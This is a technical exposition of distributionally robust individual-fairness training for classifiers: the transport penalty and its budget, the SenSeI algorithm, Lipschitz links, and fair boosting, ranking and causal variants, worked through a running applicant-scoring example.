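That best return has a simple description. For each person $x$, let $\kappa(x)$ be the largest ratio of output distance to fair distance that any counterpart $x'$ reaches, and let it be infinite if some counterpart at distance zero gets a different output. Let $L_*$ be the smallest number that $\kappa(x)$ exceeds only for a zero share of the population. Then

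$$\lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{R(\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon} = L_* .$$

For the upper bound in the proof, the output distance to any counterpart is at most $L_*$ times the fair distance for almost everybody, so averaging over a plan gives $R(\varepsilon) \le L_*\varepsilon$. For the lower bound, pick any number $K$ below $L_*$. A positive share of the population has counterparts with a ratio above $K$. Let $c$ be the average fair distance the adversary uses if it moves all of these people to such counterparts, leaving out those with very long moves if $c$ would otherwise be infinite. With a budget $\varepsilon$ below $c$, the adversary can move each of them with probability $\varepsilon/c$, which uses exactly $\varepsilon$ and produces a penalty above $K\varepsilon$. So at small budgets the return $R(\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ lies between $K$ and $L_*$, and $K$ can be arbitrarily close to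 $L_*$. If $c = 0$, the penalty stays positive as the budget shrinks, so the return grows without limit.

The number $L_*$ is the Lipschitz constant when we ignore people who make up a zero share of the population but allow any input as a counterpart for everyone else. Hence $R(\varepsilon) \le L\varepsilon$ at every budget exactly when almost every person satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant $L$ against every counterpart. A bound at a single budget is weaker. Because the return never rises as the budget grows, the bound carries over to all larger budgets but not to smaller ones.

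The score $0.05q$ with an added step of 0.01 at $q = 5$ shows that a check at a single budget can miss a jump. The adversary first pushes the people nearest the step across it, and each further person uses more of the budget. The resulting penalty is $R(\varepsilon) = 0.05\varepsilon + 0.01\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for budgets up to 0.25. A developer who checks for $L = 0.1$ at a budget of 0.05 finds a penalty of 0.0047, below the permitted 0.005. At a budget of 0.01 the same check fails, because the penalty is 0.0015 and the limit is 0.001. At a budget of one millionth the return, $R(\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, is about 10, and it keeps growing as the budget shrinks because the score jumps.

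At the other end the curve levels off. Once the budget covers the average distance to everybody's most damaging counterpart, the adversary has nothing left to gain, and the penalty stays at

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{x'} d_Y\big(h(X), h(x')\big)\Big],$$

the average of the largest output change that each person could undergo. The fair metric has dropped out of this expression altogether.

### The applicants at every budget

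For the biased score $h = 0.05q + 0.2s$, under the metric that sets a change of name at 0.1, the whole curve consists of three straight pieces:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \begin{cases} 2\varepsilon & \text{for } \varepsilon \le 0.1,\\ 0.195 + 0.05\,\varepsilon & \text{for } 0.1 \le \varepsilon \le 6.1,\\ 0.5 & \text{for } \varepsilon \ge 6.1. \end{cases}$$

On the first piece, the adversary changes only names. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it has changed every name, and the penalty equals the full bonus of 0.2. After that it can only alter qualifications, which raises the penalty by 0.05 per unit of budget. It moves former group A applicants down towards $q = 0$ and former group B applicants up towards $q = 10$, and all of them have reached those values at $\varepsilon = 6.1$.

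| Budget | Penalty with the bonus | Penalty without it | Ratio | Price, with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 40 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 40 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.05 | 4.9 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.445 | 0.25 | 1.8 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.3125 | 1.6 | 0 |

The ratio column helps an auditor tell the two classifiers apart, but training depends on which changes to the classifier lower the penalty. Write the score as $aq + bs$, with $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.2$ at the start. For budgets up to 0.1, the penalty is $\varepsilon$ times the larger of $a$ and $10b$. Halving the qualifications weight $a$ therefore doesn't lower the penalty, which pushes training to shrink only the bonus $b$ until it reaches 0.005. At a budget of 5, removing the bonus lowers the penalty by 0.195, and halving the weight on qualifications lowers it by 0.12. If past decisions favoured group A so strongly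 that removing the bonus would substantially raise the prediction loss, training may well achieve much of the reduction in the penalty by lowering the weight on qualifications instead. A large budget thus penalises the legitimate use of information, and combining it with a heavy penalty weight drives the score towards a constant.

In this example the sensible budget is about 0.1, which lets the adversary change every name but no qualifications. No formula gives this number for real data, but the Lagrange multiplier on the budget constraint offers a clue. The multiplier is the slope of the curve, and here it falls from 2 to 0.05 as the budget passes 0.1. The training algorithm already adjusts the multiplier, so a developer can run it at a few budgets and look for a similar drop.

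### When a change of name costs nothing

Many fair metrics assign distance zero to a change in a sensitive attribute. If the metric is just $|q - q'|$, the adversary can change every name without using any of the budget. The penalty of the biased score is then $0.2 + 0.05\varepsilon$ up to a budget of 6, and 0.5 beyond. As the budget shrinks to zero, this penalty falls only to 0.2, while the penalty of the score without the bonus falls to zero. In general, if the score and the metric are continuous and the input space is closed and bounded, the penalty at small budgets approaches the average, over people, of the largest output change possible at distance zero.

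No finite Lipschitz constant fits such a biased score, and no choice of $\varepsilon$ makes the adversary overlook the names. The budget now controls only how much *else* the adversary may change. (On an unbounded input space the effect can be drastic. If a classifier's raw output is linear and gives any weight at all to a free direction, the adversary can travel along that direction for ever, and the penalty is infinite at every budget.)

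Yurochkin and Sun observed this with the older method, worst-case loss training, which trains on the prediction loss at the moved inputs and has no separate penalty weight. They used artificial data with two coordinates and a metric that ignored the horizontal one, so a fair classifier needed a horizontal decision boundary. The labels were biased along the horizontal direction. Worst-case loss training gave a horizontal boundary at every budget they tried, including $\varepsilon = 0$. With the transport penalty, the boundary turned gradually from the biased position to the fair one as they varied the penalty weight $\rho$. A developer who wants to trade some fairness for accuracy should therefore adjust $\rho$. The budget controls this trade-off poorly, and may not control it at all when the metric assigns zero distance to sensitive changes.

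### An average budget and a radius for each person

Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, described exactly how much freedom an average budget gives the adversary for worst-case loss. Suppose the adversary chooses a radius $g(x)$ for every person $x$, with the radii averaging at most $\varepsilon$, and then chooses the worst input within each radius. The resulting loss never exceeds the worst case over transport plans with budget $\varepsilon$. The two are equal if the loss is continuous and the population is distributed over a compact region where no single input has positive probability. Setting every radius to $\varepsilon$ is allowed and gives ordinary adversarial training, in which each training example may change by at most $\varepsilon$.

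An average budget and a common radius can give very different results even for a score that ignores names. Suppose such a score is 0 for qualifications below 5, rises linearly to 1 at $q = 5.5$, and stays there. Only an eighth of the applicants are on the slope. If each applicant may move by at most 0.05, the average output change is about 0.014. With an average budget of 0.05, the adversary uses almost all of it on the applicants on the slope, moves them by 0.375 on average, and reaches a penalty just under 0.1. The biased classifier has the same penalty at that budget.

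Under the fair metric, a steep cut-off on qualifications is as serious a fault as a bonus for names. A change of name and a tenth of a point of qualification are equally small distances, and each score turns that distance into a difference of 0.2. An employer who thinks that qualifications near 5 deserve sharp distinctions has to build this into the metric, because no setting of the budget can express it.

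Concentration also helps detect rare but severe bias. The profession that makes up one applicant in a thousand hardly raised the penalty at a budget of 0.05. At a budget of 0.0001, the adversary uses all of it on these applicants, and the penalty is 0.0005, a hundred times what it would be without them. That penalty is still tiny, though, and an estimate from a sample of a few hundred people would probably include none of these applicants. Yurochkin and colleagues warn that their auditor, which also has an average budget, detects only violations that add up across the population.

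How strongly the adversary concentrates also depends on whether the budget limits distances or squared distances, and the experiments use squared ones. Suppose the score is smooth, with slope $g(x)$ at person $x$, and the adversary moves that person a small distance $t(x)$. The output changes by about $g(x)\,t(x)$. If the average of $t(x)$ is limited, the adversary does best to spend everything where the slope is steepest. If the average of $t(x)^2$ may not exceed $\varepsilon$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

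$$\mathbb{E}[g\,t] \le \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[g^2]},$$

and the adversary reaches this bound by moving each person in proportion to their slope. It now spreads its effort, and a rare steep spot adds little. Kuhn and colleagues give the corresponding theorem for the worst-case value of a smooth loss, in which the same root-mean-square slope appears as the leading term for small budgets.

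This milder behaviour doesn't carry over to the experiments with the transport penalty, because Yurochkin and Sun squared the output distance as well. They measured it as the mean squared difference between logits, the raw outputs that a classifier converts into probabilities. Doubling a move then quadruples both the budget it uses and its effect, so spreading the budget brings no advantage. The results on the shape of the curve still apply because their proofs don't use the triangle inequality. The return at tiny budgets is again the worst ratio in the population, but the ratio is now between squared distances.

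### The link with Lipschitz regularisation

Statisticians knew a close relative of the bound $R(\varepsilon) \le L\varepsilon$ before anybody applied it to fairness. The 1-Wasserstein distance $W_1$ between two populations is the smallest average distance by which one must move people to turn the first population into the second. All populations within distance $\varepsilon$ of $P$ form a ball around it, and the adversary can produce any of them with a budget of $\varepsilon$. For a loss $f$ with Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ and a finite average, Kuhn and colleagues prove that

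$$\sup_{Q:\, W_1(Q, P) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[f] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P[f] + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(f).$$

The right-hand side is the objective of Lipschitz regularisation, a standard method that adds a multiple of the Lipschitz constant to the ordinary loss. The transport penalty satisfies the same inequality with zero in place of the ordinary loss, because the output distance between a person and themselves is zero.

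The inequality is often an equality, in which case guarding against moved populations is the same as penalising the Lipschitz constant. Equality holds whenever the loss is convex and the input space is all of $\mathbb{R}^d$. This covers the transport penalty when the raw output is linear, because the distance between a person's output and a counterpart's is then convex in the counterpart. Cranko and colleagues extended the convex case to much more general spaces and bounded the gap for losses that are not convex. Their bound compares the loss with the highest convex function that lies below it. For a score between 0 and 1 on an unbounded space, this convex function is a constant. The bound then allows the gap to be as large as $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ itself, so it is no use to a developer.

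A condition that suits classifiers better comes from Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*. They do not require convexity, and their metric may put different people at distance zero. They ask for two things:

- Measured from the data points, the loss never changes by more than $L$ times the distance moved.
- Every data point has a counterpart at a distance of at least $\varepsilon$ whose ratio comes as close to $L$ as one likes.

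Equality holds because, if the counterpart lies at distance $d \ge \varepsilon$, the adversary can move a share $\varepsilon/d$ of that data point's mass there, which uses exactly the budget $\varepsilon$ and gains $L\varepsilon$.

The same argument applies to pairs and explains the first corner in the applicants' curve. Every applicant has a counterpart with ratio 2, the same person under another name, at a distance of 0.1. For budgets up to 0.1, the second condition holds and the penalty is exactly $2\varepsilon$. For larger budgets, the counterpart is too close for the condition to hold, and the curve departs from the line $2\varepsilon$.

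Chu and colleagues found the same bend in the hard sigmoid, a standard component of neural networks that is 0 up to $-1$, rises in a straight line, and is 1 from 1 onwards. With a single data point at 0, where the function equals one half, the worst case rises with slope one half until the budget reaches 1 and then stays at 1. From a data point at $-3$, the adversary must first cross a flat stretch, so the best ratio of increase to distance it can reach is one quarter, although the function's Lipschitz constant is one half. The relevant constant depends on where the data lie, as $L_*$ does.

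When scores have a fixed range, equality must fail at large budgets, because $L\varepsilon$ keeps growing with the budget while the output distance is bounded. Lipschitz regularisation therefore describes the transport penalty well at small budgets but poorly at large ones. It also does not make the penalty easy to compute. Kuhn and colleagues note that finding the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for some simple convex losses, and Cranko and colleagues cite the same result for neural networks.

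### How researchers choose the budget

A value of $\varepsilon$ is meaningful only relative to the units of the fair metric. Multiplying every fair distance and the budget by ten leaves the adversary with exactly the same transport plans. A budget of 0.1 may therefore be stricter in one study than in another, and squaring the distances also changes what it means.

Yurochkin and Sun chose $\varepsilon$ and the other settings by grid search, trying combinations from a fixed list on a separate train-test split of the data. They then kept the chosen values for ten repetitions on new splits. The chosen $\varepsilon$ was 0 for detecting toxic comments, 0.1 for predicting occupations from short biographies, and 0.01 for predicting income from census records. (In their code, the variable `ro` holds the budget $\varepsilon$, and `fair_reg` holds the penalty weight $\rho$.) Their definition requires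 a positive budget, but 0 works in the toxic comment experiment because their metric assigns zero distance to changes along certain sensitive directions, and they let the adversary search only along those directions.

For worst-case loss training, Yurochkin and colleagues set the input-space budget to 0.1 for classifying the sentiment of words and 0.001 for the income data, a tenth of the value in the later paper. They reported that bad settings were immediately obvious during training and easy to correct, so they used no tuning tools.

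These budgets can be interpreted directly for the income data. Both papers rescaled each continuous feature to have a standard deviation of 1, and both used squared distances. A budget of 0.01 lets the adversary shift everybody's age by a tenth of a standard deviation, and 0.001 allows about a thirtieth. The data record occupation as a row of zeros with a single 1, so changing it adds a squared distance of up to 2, and a budget of 0.01 lets the adversary do this for about one person in 200. Changes of race and gender add no distance in either paper. The adversary can thus vary the sensitive features at will and everything else very little, which resembles the applicant example near the budget of 0.1. The budgets in the text experiments can't be interpreted this way, because the distances are between vectors of several hundred numbers taken from a language model or a table of word meanings.

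The search for counterparts can impose a tighter limit than the budget does. Yurochkin and colleagues always set the step size outside the sensitive directions to a tenth of the budget. On the income data, they took 40 steps of 0.0001 with the Adam optimiser, which typically shifts each feature by no more than about the step size at a time. No feature of any person could therefore change by much more than 0.004 outside the sensitive directions. An adversary with such short steps cannot concentrate its budget on a few long moves, even if the definition permits them, so in practice the average budget works much like a radius for each person.

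Very small positive budgets also create a statistical difficulty. The slope of $R$ at $\varepsilon$ is at most $R(\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, because a concave curve that starts at or above zero is never steeper at a point than the line from the origin to that point. This limit can become very large as the budget shrinks, and Yurochkin and Sun's bound on the error of a sample estimate grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$.

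Grid search chooses the budget based on test results, not on how much difference between two people a fair classifier may ignore. A developer could instead pick a change that should have almost no effect on anyone's outcome, calculate its distance under the fair metric, and set $\varepsilon$ to that distance. For the applicants, the change is a new name, which gives a budget of 0.1. If the penalties at half and twice that budget lead to a different conclusion about the classifier, the developer should report the penalty at all three budgets.

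## How is a classifier trained with the penalty?

With a budget in hand, a developer trains the classifier by minimising the ordinary prediction loss plus $\rho$ times the transport penalty. In the dual form, with $\theta$ for the weights of the network, this objective is

$$F(\theta, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(Y, h_\theta(X)\big) + \rho\Big(\lambda\varepsilon + \sup_{x'}\big\{d_Y(h_\theta(X), h_\theta(x')) - \lambda\, d_X(X, x')\big\}\Big)\Big].$$

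Yurochkin and Sun call their algorithm SenSeI, short for Sensitive Set Invariance. Each step draws a batch of examples, looks for each example's worst counterpart, adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ and then updates the weights.

### One step of the algorithm

The batch consists of $B$ labelled examples $(X_b, Y_b)$. Yurochkin and Sun made every class equally common in each batch, because more than 80 per cent of the comments in one of their data sets were harmless and about 75 per cent of the people in another earned less than $50,000. Balancing also changes the penalty slightly, because the adversary now moves a population in which toxic comments are overrepresented.

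For each example, the algorithm then looks for

$$x'_b \leftarrow \arg\max_{x'} \big\{ d_Y(h_\theta(X_b), h_\theta(x')) - \lambda\, d_X(X_b, x') \big\}$$

while the weights and the price stay fixed. It does so by gradient ascent: it computes how the expression changes with each coordinate of $x'$, moves $x'$ a short way uphill and repeats. Each search ignores the other examples, which is valid only because the second marginal is free. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, writes the definition with both marginals fixed, and this line of the algorithm would not work for that version.

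When both distances are squared, as they are in the experiments, the search has to start slightly away from $X_b$, because both gradients are zero at $X_b$ and $x'$ would never move. Yurochkin and Sun also split the search into two stages with separate step sizes. One stage searches only along the sensitive directions, and the other searches the whole input space.

Next comes the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\Big\{0,\; \lambda - \eta\rho\Big(\varepsilon - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b} d_X(X_b, x'_b)\Big)\Big\},$$

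where $\eta$ is the step size. The bracket, multiplied by $\rho$, is the derivative of $F$ with respect to $\lambda$, estimated on the batch. (The best counterpart also shifts when the price changes, but at a maximum a small shift has no first-order effect.) Since training minimises over $\lambda$, the update subtracts the derivative. If the batch overspent, its average distance exceeds $\varepsilon$, the bracket is negative and the price rises, which makes long moves less attractive in the next search. If the batch underspent, the price falls. No single batch has to respect the budget.

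Finally, the algorithm updates the weights on both terms:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_b \Big[\partial_\theta\, \ell\big(Y_b, h_\theta(X_b)\big) + \rho\, \partial_\theta\, d_Y\big(h_\theta(X_b), h_\theta(x'_b)\big)\Big].$$

The terms $\lambda\varepsilon$ and $\lambda d_X$ drop out because they do not contain $\theta$. The counterpart counts as a constant here, and it has no label. The second term pulls the two outputs towards each other. IBM's *inFairness.fairalgo.sensei* module is an open-source implementation. The user supplies the network, the two distances, the loss, $\rho$, $\varepsilon$, and the number and size of the search steps.

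### Training on the applicants

Suppose the labels in the applicant example are past scores that contain the bonus, $Y = 0.05q + 0.2s$. The model is $h = 0.05q + bs$, so training chooses only the bonus $b$. The loss is squared error and the budget is 0.1, enough to change every name.

Only group A applicants, half the population, have $s = 1$, so the average loss is $\tfrac12(0.2 - b)^2$. The penalty is $\max(b, 0.005)$, because the adversary either changes every name or shifts every qualification by a tenth of a point, whichever moves the scores more. Training therefore minimises

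$$\tfrac12(0.2 - b)^2 + \rho\max(b,\, 0.005).$$

While $b$ is above 0.005, the derivative is $-(0.2 - b) + \rho$, which is zero at $b = 0.2 - \rho$. The best bonus is

$$b = \max(0.2 - \rho,\; 0.005).$$

A penalty weight of 0.05 leaves a bonus of 0.15, and a weight of 0.15 leaves 0.05.

When the weight $\rho$ is at least 0.195, the bonus stays at 0.005. At that size, a change of name moves the score no more than a tenth of a point of qualification does, and both changes have a fair distance of 0.1. A smaller bonus would therefore raise the loss without lowering the penalty. If the metric assigned zero distance to a change of name, the adversary would change every name and still have its whole budget for qualifications. The penalty would then be $b + 0.005$, and the best bonus would be $\max(0.2 - \rho, 0)$, which reaches zero at $\rho = 0.2$.

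Training starts with the bonus at $b = 0.2$, the multiplier on distance at 1, and $\rho = 0.15$. Changing a name gains 0.2, minus 0.1 for distance, so the search changes every name. The average distance then equals the budget exactly, and the multiplier stays at 1. The loss has no gradient at this point, but the penalty has a gradient of 0.15, so the bonus shrinks. Once it falls below 0.1, the gain from changing a name is smaller than the deduction for distance, and the search leaves every input unchanged. The average distance is now below the budget, so the multiplier falls until changing names yields a net gain again. Meanwhile, only the loss acts on $b$, which rises slightly. The multiplier follows the bonus down in small steps until the bonus settles near 0.05.

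The same abrupt changes also let training handle a budget that covers only half the names. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the multiplier stays near the value where the gain from changing a name equals the penalty for the distance, so the search changes all the names in some steps and none in others. For the multiplier to stay level over many steps, the average distance has to be 0.05, which means that names change in half of the steps. The bonus then receives half of the penalty's gradient on average, which is the correct amount.

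So far the weight on qualifications has stayed at 0.05. Now let training choose this weight, $a$, as well, together with a constant term, which cancels in every comparison and so escapes the penalty. For budgets from 0.1 to 6.1, and as long as the bonus exceeds $0.1a$, the penalty is

$$b + (\varepsilon - 0.1)\,a.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ only the bonus appears in it. At $\varepsilon = 1$ it is $b + 0.9a$, so training pays for using qualifications too. With $\rho = 0.02$ the best weights are:

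| Budget | Weight on qualifications, $a$ | Bonus, $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.065 | 0.130 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.144 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.204 |

At the small budget, the weight on qualifications increases. Group A applicants are on average two points better qualified, so a larger weight recovers some of the accuracy lost by shrinking the bonus. The penalty on $a$ limits this effect at a budget of 1 and outweighs it above 2.1. At a budget of 5, the classifier loses much of the information in qualifications and relies more on names to compensate, so the bonus ends slightly larger than with no penalty.

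### What the search costs

Each search step sends the batch through the network and back, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update. Yurochkin and Sun used 10 search steps per update to classify toxic comments, 60 to predict occupations and 100 to predict incomes. On the income data, each of their 200,000 updates therefore took roughly a hundred times as much computation as an ordinary one.

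This was feasible because the networks were small, with a single hidden layer of 100 units for incomes and 2,000 for the texts. BERT, a language model, had already turned each text into 768 numbers, and the adversary altered those numbers directly, so a counterpart it found might not correspond to any sentence a person could write. Searching through BERT itself would make every step take much more computation. Fewer steps save time, but a search that stops early underestimates the penalty.

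### What convergence promises

Yurochkin and Sun use a general theorem by Ghadimi and Lan on stochastic gradient methods to show that the algorithm converges. If $F$ is smooth, meaning its gradient never changes abruptly, the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where no small change to the weights or the dual variable lowers $F$ to first order. Bringing the average squared gradient below a tolerance $\tau$ takes on the order of $1/\tau^2$ steps, so halving $\tau$ quadruples the number of steps.

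A stationary point isn't necessarily a good classifier. A network whose hidden units are all stuck at zero gives everyone the same score, so its penalty is zero, and it can be stationary although it predicts nothing. Even the true minimum may not be fair, because the theorem concerns the sum of loss and penalty. At $\rho = 0.05$, the best possible applicant score still keeps three quarters of the bonus.

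If this were a production system, I would be more worried about the smoothness assumption, because the penalty in the applicant example already violates it with a kink at $b = 0.005$.

In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017), Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi showed when the worst-case loss is smooth. They fix the weight on the distance term in advance. If it is large enough compared with the curvature of the loss, the inner search has a single peak, gradient ascent finds it quickly, and the objective is smooth. SenSeI's weight changes during training and may fall below that level. A fair metric with free directions causes a deeper problem. The guarantee fails along these directions, which matter most for fairness, because the distance term is flat there and no weight, however large, gives the search a single peak.

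### Trees

Gradient boosting, which is popular for tabular data such as credit records, builds a classifier by adding small decision trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of the sum so far. A tree's output is constant within each region of the input space and jumps at the borders. Its gradient with respect to the input is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient ascent can't tell which way to move the input.

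Vargo, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting*, replaced the continuous search with a search over a list. Their adversary may move a person only to the features of somebody in the training data. They also returned to worst-case loss, with labels kept. With $\Pi_{ij}$ for the share of the population that moves from person $j$ to the features of person $i$, the adversary solves

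$$\max_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\, \ell\big(f(x_i), y_j\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\, d_X(x_i, x_j)^2 \le \varepsilon, \qquad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = \frac1n \;\text{ for each } j.$$

This is a linear program that uses the values of the loss but not its derivative with respect to the input. Its solution gives each record two weights, one for each label, and the next tree fits the reweighted data. Suppose the trees so far score group A too high. The adversary takes a group B applicant who defaulted and gives them the features of a similar group A applicant. The score is higher there, so the default produces a larger loss. The next tree is trained with that group A record labelled as a default, so it lowers the record's score.

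The program has $n^2$ unknowns, about 1.3 billion for the 36,177 training records of the income data. Its dual again has a single unknown, the Lagrange multiplier, which Vargo and colleagues find by sampling. Recovering the plan still takes on the order of $n^2$ operations, or $nm$ if each person has at most $m$ near neighbours and the developer lists them in advance. On the income data, 200 steps of fair boosting took about 1,456 seconds with a graphics processor, while 1,000 steps of plain boosting took 202 seconds without one, so each fair step took about 36 times as long.

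The restricted adversary misses some unfairness because it can only use counterparts that are already in the data. For a group A applicant with $q = 7$, the closest group B applicant on the list lies at distance 1.1 instead of 0.1. Vargo and colleagues therefore assume that the data cover the whole input space, meaning that every ball of radius $r$ contains at least a fixed multiple of $r^d$ of the population, where $d$ is the dimension. The error from the restriction then shrinks like $n^{-1/(2d)}$. Halving it takes 16 times as much data in two dimensions and about a million times as much in ten, although they argue that the effective dimension can be much lower. Their proof also assumes that the loss changes at a bounded rate under the fair metric. The method was designed for trees, but a tree whose output jumps between arbitrarily close inputs violates this assumption.

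### Rankings

A search engine for job candidates outputs a ranking rather than a score for one person. *Individually Fair Ranking* (Bower, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2021) keeps the transport penalty but treats each query $q$, which is a set of $n$ candidates, as one input. The counterpart of a query is another set of $n$ candidates, such as the same people with their genders switched.

The fair distance between two queries is itself a transport problem:

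$$d_Q(q, q') = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\, d_X(x_i, x'_j), \qquad \text{with every row and column of } \Pi \text{ adding up to } \tfrac1n.$$

The distance between two sets of candidates is the average distance between matched candidates, using the matching that makes this average smallest. Both marginals are fixed in this matching because every candidate must be matched. In the outer problem, which moves whole queries, the second marginal is still free and the dual formula is unchanged. Each search step now requires solving a small matching problem before computing a gradient.

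A ranking changes abruptly when two scores cross, so the model outputs a probability distribution over rankings. It draws candidates one at a time from those who remain, each with probability proportional to the exponential of their score. Training maximises the expected quality of the ranking minus $\rho$ times the penalty. For example, a group A candidate with $q = 5$ and a group B candidate with $q = 6$ have biased scores of 0.45 and 0.30, so the weaker candidate comes first with probability 0.54. Switching the names lowers that probability to 0.44, although the two queries are only 0.1 apart.

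In their experiments, Bower and colleagues measured the output distance as half the squared difference between the two lists of scores, taken position by position. The matching distance ignores positions, so if the adversary only lists the same candidates in another order, that distance is zero even though the lists of scores differ. An exact search could find such reorderings and so penalise any spread in the scores, fair or not. Gradient ascent from the original list is less likely to find them, because the candidates would have to pass through positions where the matching distance is large. The printed algorithm also adds the correction to the weight on the matching distance, where SenSeI subtracts it. With that sign, the weight would fall when the adversary moved the queries too far, so it is presumably a misprint.

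### A formula in place of the search

For some models, the search has an exact analytical solution. Ehyaei and colleagues derived one for worst-case loss under a causal model, in which each feature is a function of its causes plus its own noise term. Their fair metric compares only the noise terms of the non-sensitive features, so a person is at distance zero from a twin with the same noise terms but a different sensitive attribute.

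Let the score be linear with weights $\theta$, and let the causal model be linear too, with a matrix $M$ that turns noise terms into features. For a budget $\varepsilon$ on the average distance, the worst-case loss over $N$ people is

$$\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \max_{a}\, \ell\big(\text{twin}_a(v_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \varepsilon\, L_\ell\, \big\| P(M^\top \theta) \big\|_*,$$

where $v_i$ and $y_i$ are the features and label of person $i$, $a$ runs over the values of the sensitive attribute, and $P$ keeps the non-sensitive coordinates. The norm is the largest change in score that a move of length 1 can produce, and $L_\ell$ is the steepest rate at which the loss responds to the score. The second term replaces the whole continuous search. The maximum over twins remains, but for a binary attribute it only compares two numbers.

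The formula requires a known causal model, a sensitive attribute with a bounded range, and a loss, such as absolute error, that keeps its steepest rate of change over arbitrarily long moves. Ehyaei and colleagues prove a similar formula for squared error with a budget on squared distances. In that formula, the norm is added to the square root of the twin term, and the sum is then squared.

In the applicant example, with absolute error and a weight of $a = 0.05$ on qualifications, the result of training depends heavily on the causal model, even though the data are the same. If names have no effect on qualifications, the formula gives $(0.2 + b)/2 + 0.05\varepsilon$ for a bonus $b$ between 0 and 0.2, so training removes the bonus. If belonging to group A instead causes the two extra points of average qualification, say through better schools, the twin of a group A applicant with $q = 6$ is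 a group B applicant with $q = 4$. Training then sets $b = -0.1$, a bonus for group B that exactly offsets the two points.

For nonlinear causal models and smooth nonlinear losses, Ehyaei and colleagues give only an approximation, whose error shrinks like the square of the budget. It replaces the norm with an average of the loss's gradient at each person's worst twin. A gradient describes the slope at one point, so the formula can miss a steep change in the score that begins a short distance away. A search with enough steps could reach that change.

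## Why penalise worst-case output differences rather than something simpler?

Training with the transport penalty is slow because it involves a search for counterparts, and several other methods have the same goal. One still searches, but measures the prediction loss at the counterpart instead of the change in output. Others measure the change in output but take the counterpart from a prepared list or from the data, so they need no search.

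### Worst-case loss

Worst-case loss training is the older method of Yurochkin and colleagues, who call it Sensitive Subspace Robustness, or SenSR. It minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}}(h) = \sup_{\Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\Pi\big[\ell(Y, h(X'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\Pi\big[d_X(X, X')\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where the adversary moves each person from $X$ to $X'$ and the label $Y$ stays the same. (The original squares the distance.) The dual form closely resembles that of the transport penalty:

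$$L_{\text{adv}}(h) = \inf_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big\{\ell(Y, h(x')) - \lambda\, d_X(X, x')\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

Under the transport penalty, the adversary tries to push the output at $x'$ away from the original output $h(X)$. The only change is that the adversary now tries to push that output away from the training label, so $h(X)$ no longer appears in the objective.

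A simple inequality connects the two methods. Suppose that changing the output by some distance changes the loss by at most $K$ times that distance. Then moving a person from $X$ to $X'$ adds at most $K\,d_Y(h(X), h(X'))$ to their loss, and averaging over any plan within the budget gives

$$L_{\text{adv}}(h) \le L(h) + K\,R(h),$$

where $L(h)$ is the ordinary loss. For the usual loss in binary classification, $K$ is 1 if the output distance is the difference between logits. A classifier with a low loss and a low transport penalty therefore has a low worst-case loss as well.

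The applicants show what this means for training. Let the labels again be past scores with the bonus, $Y = 0.05q + 0.2s$, let the model be $h = 0.05q + bs$ with $b$ between 0 and 0.2, and measure the loss by absolute error. Every damaging move now pushes the score further from the label, so the inequality is an equality with $K = 1$. Worst-case loss training is then the same as training with the transport penalty and a penalty weight fixed at $\rho = 1$. If a change of name has distance zero, the objective is

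$$\underbrace{\tfrac12(0.2 - b)}_{\text{ordinary loss}} + \underbrace{b + 0.05\,\varepsilon}_{\text{transport penalty}}.$$

The best bonus is zero for any budget $\varepsilon$, because $\varepsilon$ multiplies only the weight on qualifications. This explains why training on the worst-case loss produced the same fair boundary at every budget in Yurochkin and Sun's artificial data.

In the formula that Ehyaei and colleagues derived for linear models, the budget likewise affects only the term for non-sensitive features. The budget is therefore an adjustable weight, but when the metric assigns distance zero to changes along sensitive directions, it controls how strongly the score may depend on legitimate features. If a change of name has distance 0.1 instead, the transport penalty is $10\varepsilon b$ for small budgets, and the budget does control how heavily training penalises the bonus. The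 usual complaint that worst-case loss training offers no way to trade fairness against accuracy is therefore correct for metrics with zero-distance sensitive directions, which most of the experiments use, but not for every metric.

The inequality doesn't work in the other direction, because two different outputs can have the same loss. Suppose a classifier predicts occupations from biographies, and one biography describes a physician. With a man's name, the classifier gives probabilities of 0.6 for physician, 0.3 for surgeon and 0.1 for nurse. With a woman's name, it gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The standard loss depends only on the probability of the correct occupation, so the adversary can't increase it by changing the name. The statistical distance between the two outputs is 0.2, and the transport penalty includes all of it. (With only two classes, the loss under a given label determines both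 probabilities, so different outputs can't have the same loss.) Yurochkin and Sun say more generally that similar outputs imply similar losses, and they call their own requirement the stronger one.

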